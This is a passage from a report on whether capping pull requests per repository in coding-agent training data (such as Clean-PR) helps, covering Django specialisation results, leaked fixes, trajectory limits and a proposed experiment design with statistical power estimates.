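| 4,000 from Django and 4,000 from SymPy | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| 10,000 from many other projects | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Teacher model | 51.2% | 48.9% |

The first row somewhat overstates the benefit of specialisation. Shen and colleagues tried several filters, such as dropping trajectories with long patches, and the headline result for each project comes from the filter that scored best on its benchmark tasks. Without a filter, the Django specialist still beat general training by 4.3 points, or ten tasks, but the SymPy specialist scored 2.2 points below general training. There is therefore fairly good evidence for specialisation on Django but little on SymPy. For Sphinx, the documentation tool, even the best filter left the specialist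 six points behind its teacher.

Shen and colleagues also varied the share of Django data (α). The model trained only on Django data (α = 1) matched its teacher after about 8,000 trajectories, while the one trained without any (α = 0) still hadn't at 16,000. Mixtures fell in between, and more Django data generally led to higher scores on Django. The effect was already statistically significant at 1,500 trajectories, where α values of 0.75 and 1 both beat general data.

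Leaked fixes could explain some of this gain. The Django data came from five versions of the code, spread evenly from the earliest benchmark task to the latest. The later versions contain the fixes for many earlier tasks, so an agent that opened a fixed file would have copied the corrected code into its trajectory. Shen and colleagues stress that they generated the data without using the benchmark's issues or solutions, but the fixes were already in the code. Using only code from before the first test task, as in the SymPy experiment, would have avoided the problem.

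Whatever its cause, a gain on Django can make a dataset look better than it is. Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the filtered specialist's 6.6-point advantage over general training on Django would raise the total score by about 3 points, even if the model didn't improve on any other project.

Clean-PR avoids this by leaving out the SWE-bench projects altogether. SWE-bench therefore can't show whether the cap makes the model worse at the large projects it limits, because none of those projects is in the test.

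### What carries over to other projects

Some of what a model can learn from a project's pull requests is useful only there, and some applies almost everywhere. Django's history might teach all of the following:

| What the model might learn | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| Username rules are in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` | Django and its forks |
| How Django's `QuerySet` class builds database queries | Django and websites that use it |
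| A bug fix should come with a test | Most well-run projects |
| `$` in a Python pattern also matches before a final newline | Any Python project |
| Search for a name, open the file and make a small edit | Almost any project |

This division is conjecture, because no study has traced a model's success on a task to particular facts in its training data. Shen and colleagues think their specialist did well because its weights already held knowledge of the project, while the teacher could learn about the code only by reading it during the task. Their scores are consistent with that explanation but are not a test of it.

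There is better evidence that general working habits transfer. Xie and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on four kinds of exercise, such as finding a function or listing the other functions it calls. None of the exercises required fixing a reported bug, but the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 32.4%. Its patches changed the right file in 75.4% of tasks, up from 45.6%, and it got stuck repeating the same action much less often. It had apparently learned to search a codebase and use its editing tools, which helps on any project.

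Xie and colleagues also trained on the 12 SWE-bench projects themselves, again with 500 trajectories, and found no benefit. The experiment was very different from the Django one, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. It used an average of about 42 trajectories per project, while Shen and colleagues used thousands from one project. Adding a comment to a function may also teach a model less about how the code works than changing the function would. A model may need many substantial examples before it knows a project well enough to benefit, though nobody has tested how many.

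Models can also apply habits from their training data where those habits do harm. Yang and colleagues' main model, trained only on Python projects, solved 8.4% of 300 tasks in nine other languages, up from 6.5% before training. Among the attempts they examined, they found edits that resembled Python in files written in other languages. A model trained on too much Django data might similarly apply Django's conventions to projects that don't use them. That would be a good reason for a cap, but the only support for it here is the analogy with Python.

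A variety of programming languages can also help. Adding Clean-PR's other 11 languages to its Python data raised the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which has only Python projects, from 27.8% to 30.6%. The combined dataset also had more than four times as many tokens as the Python data alone, so some of the gain may come from size.

### A limit on trajectories is not a repository cap

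Builders of executable datasets sometimes limit how often a single task appears. An agent can attempt the same task many times, and easy tasks produce more successful trajectories than hard ones. Yang and colleagues found that training on tasks the agent had solved repeatedly made the model worse, so they kept at most three trajectories per task, which reduced their collection from 6,457 to 5,016.

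Capping each task at three trajectories prevents repetition but does little to limit a large project, which can have hundreds of tasks. The final dataset covers 123 repositories, and the 12 largest supply 42% of the data. The largest contributor, with 378 trajectories, is moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. From the published counts, the effective number of repositories must be between 33 and 46.

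A repository cap of 100 trajectories would remove another 906, or 18%, all from the ten largest contributors. It would not affect a task with three trajectories in a small project, so a dataset may need both limits.

The reason repeated tasks do harm is uncertain. Yang and colleagues suspected that easy trajectories were the cause, but in a separate experiment they found no strong link between a task's estimated difficulty and its value for training. The repetition itself may do the harm, because the model trains on nearly the same solution several times.

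Zhao and colleagues build working environments for at most ten pull requests per repository, because each environment takes an agent a lot of work to build. Other pull requests can then reuse the environment closest to them in time. The limit saves computing power and lets the system cover more projects, but it doesn't cap the number of tasks, so a large project with a stable setup could still supply hundreds.

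### An experiment that would test the cap

Measuring the effect of a cap would require models that differ only in the cap. Clean-PR's pipeline would be a good starting point because, just before the cap, it had 2.59 million pull requests with the same format and filters. A team could train models on this pool with caps of 100, 500 and 2,000 pull requests per repository, and with no cap.

**Equal budgets.** A tighter cap leaves less data, so every model should train on the same number of tokens. The tightest cap sets the budget, and the team would sample the other versions down to match it. For a repository with *nᵢ* pull requests and a cap of *c*, the expected share of the sampled pull requests is

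min(*nᵢ*, *c*) / (sum of min(*nⱼ*, *c*) over all repositories)

Suppose the pool has one project with 20,000 pull requests, ten with 1,000 each and 700 with 100 each. If all pull requests are equally long, the budget is the 71,100 that remain under a cap of 100:

| Cap | From the largest project | From each mid-sized project | From each small project | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
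| None | 14,220 | 711 | 71 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 1,734 | 867 | 87 | 320 |
| 500 | 471 | 471 | 94 | 585 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 711 |

If scores rise with the logarithm of the effective number, the loosest cap would produce roughly three quarters of the total gain in this example. The tighter caps would add little and greatly reduce the training data from the largest project. The experiment could test this prediction directly.

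Pull requests vary in length, so the team should sample until it reaches the token budget and report the resulting shares. It should also avoid repeating examples more in one version than in another, since repetition could affect the result.

**Three groups of test projects.** A single benchmark score would hide the trade-off. The test should cover:

- large projects with more than 2,000 pull requests in the pool, which every cap limits;
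- small projects with fewer than 100, which no cap limits;
- projects that the team has removed from the training data completely.

For the first two groups, the training data should end before the earliest test task, so that it can't contain the fixes. The team should also block forks and copies of the projects in the third group. The results could then separate several explanations:

| Large projects | Unseen projects | Likely meaning of the change under a tighter cap |
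|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | The cap trades knowledge of large projects for general skill |
| No change | Better | Variety helps, and the discarded examples were redundant |
| Worse | No change | The cap costs familiarity and gains nothing elsewhere |
| No change | No change | The cap doesn't matter at this scale |

The small projects serve as a check, but a tighter cap gives them a slightly larger share of the training budget, so a modest gain on them wouldn't prove that the model had improved in general.

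The team should also record how often each model finds the right file. If tighter caps make a model memorize less about where code is in large projects, this rate may fall before the number of solved tasks does.

Comparing two models requires enough tasks from enough projects. If the models disagree on a fifth of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2/*n*), which is 3.2 points for 200 tasks. Detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 900 tasks in each group.

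Those tasks should come from many repositories. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports 1,600 runs of one agent on tasks from 22 repositories. Among the larger repositories, with 10 to 24 tasks each, the share of solved runs ranged from 7% to 34%. A change that helps in one repository can therefore raise the overall solve rate while doing nothing in the others. The analysis should treat each repository as a unit, for example by resampling whole repositories when calculating the margin of error. Even 900 tasks would be weak evidence about large projects in general if they all came from three of them.

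**Several seeds.** Training and testing both involve chance, and so does the choice of pull requests under a cap. Each seed should therefore bring a new sample and a newly trained model. Across 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each, Shen and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points. If a difference should be at least twice its standard error, comparing two models takes

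*n* ≈ 8 × (standard deviation / difference)²

seeds for each model. That means three seeds to detect a difference of 2 points, and 12 to detect 1 point. Shen and colleagues' table recommends about 15 seeds for a 1-point effect, although the formula they print gives only six because it ignores the noise in the second model.

Testing four caps with three seeds each would mean training 12 models. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, mid-training on the Python data took 60 hours on 32 graphics processors and fine-tuning took another 38 hours, so 12 models would take 49 days. A budget of one billion tokens would reduce this to about 27 days. A smaller model would need even less compute, but mid-training on Clean-PR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 6 points, compared with 13 for the larger one, so the effect of a cap might be harder to detect.

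The base model, Qwen, was already trained on a lot of public code, which probably covered the largest projects well. Capping those projects' pull requests later can't undo that training, so the drop in performance on them may look smaller in such an experiment than it would with a model trained from scratch.

A comparison at equal budgets also ignores the data that a cap discards. Clean-PR's cap discarded 4.3 billion of 22 billion tokens, and a builder who dropped the cap could train on all 22 billion. The team should therefore repeat the comparison using all the data that each cap leaves. If the uncapped model did worse at equal budgets but did better with all its data, a more balanced mix would be better per token, but not by enough to justify discarding the rest.
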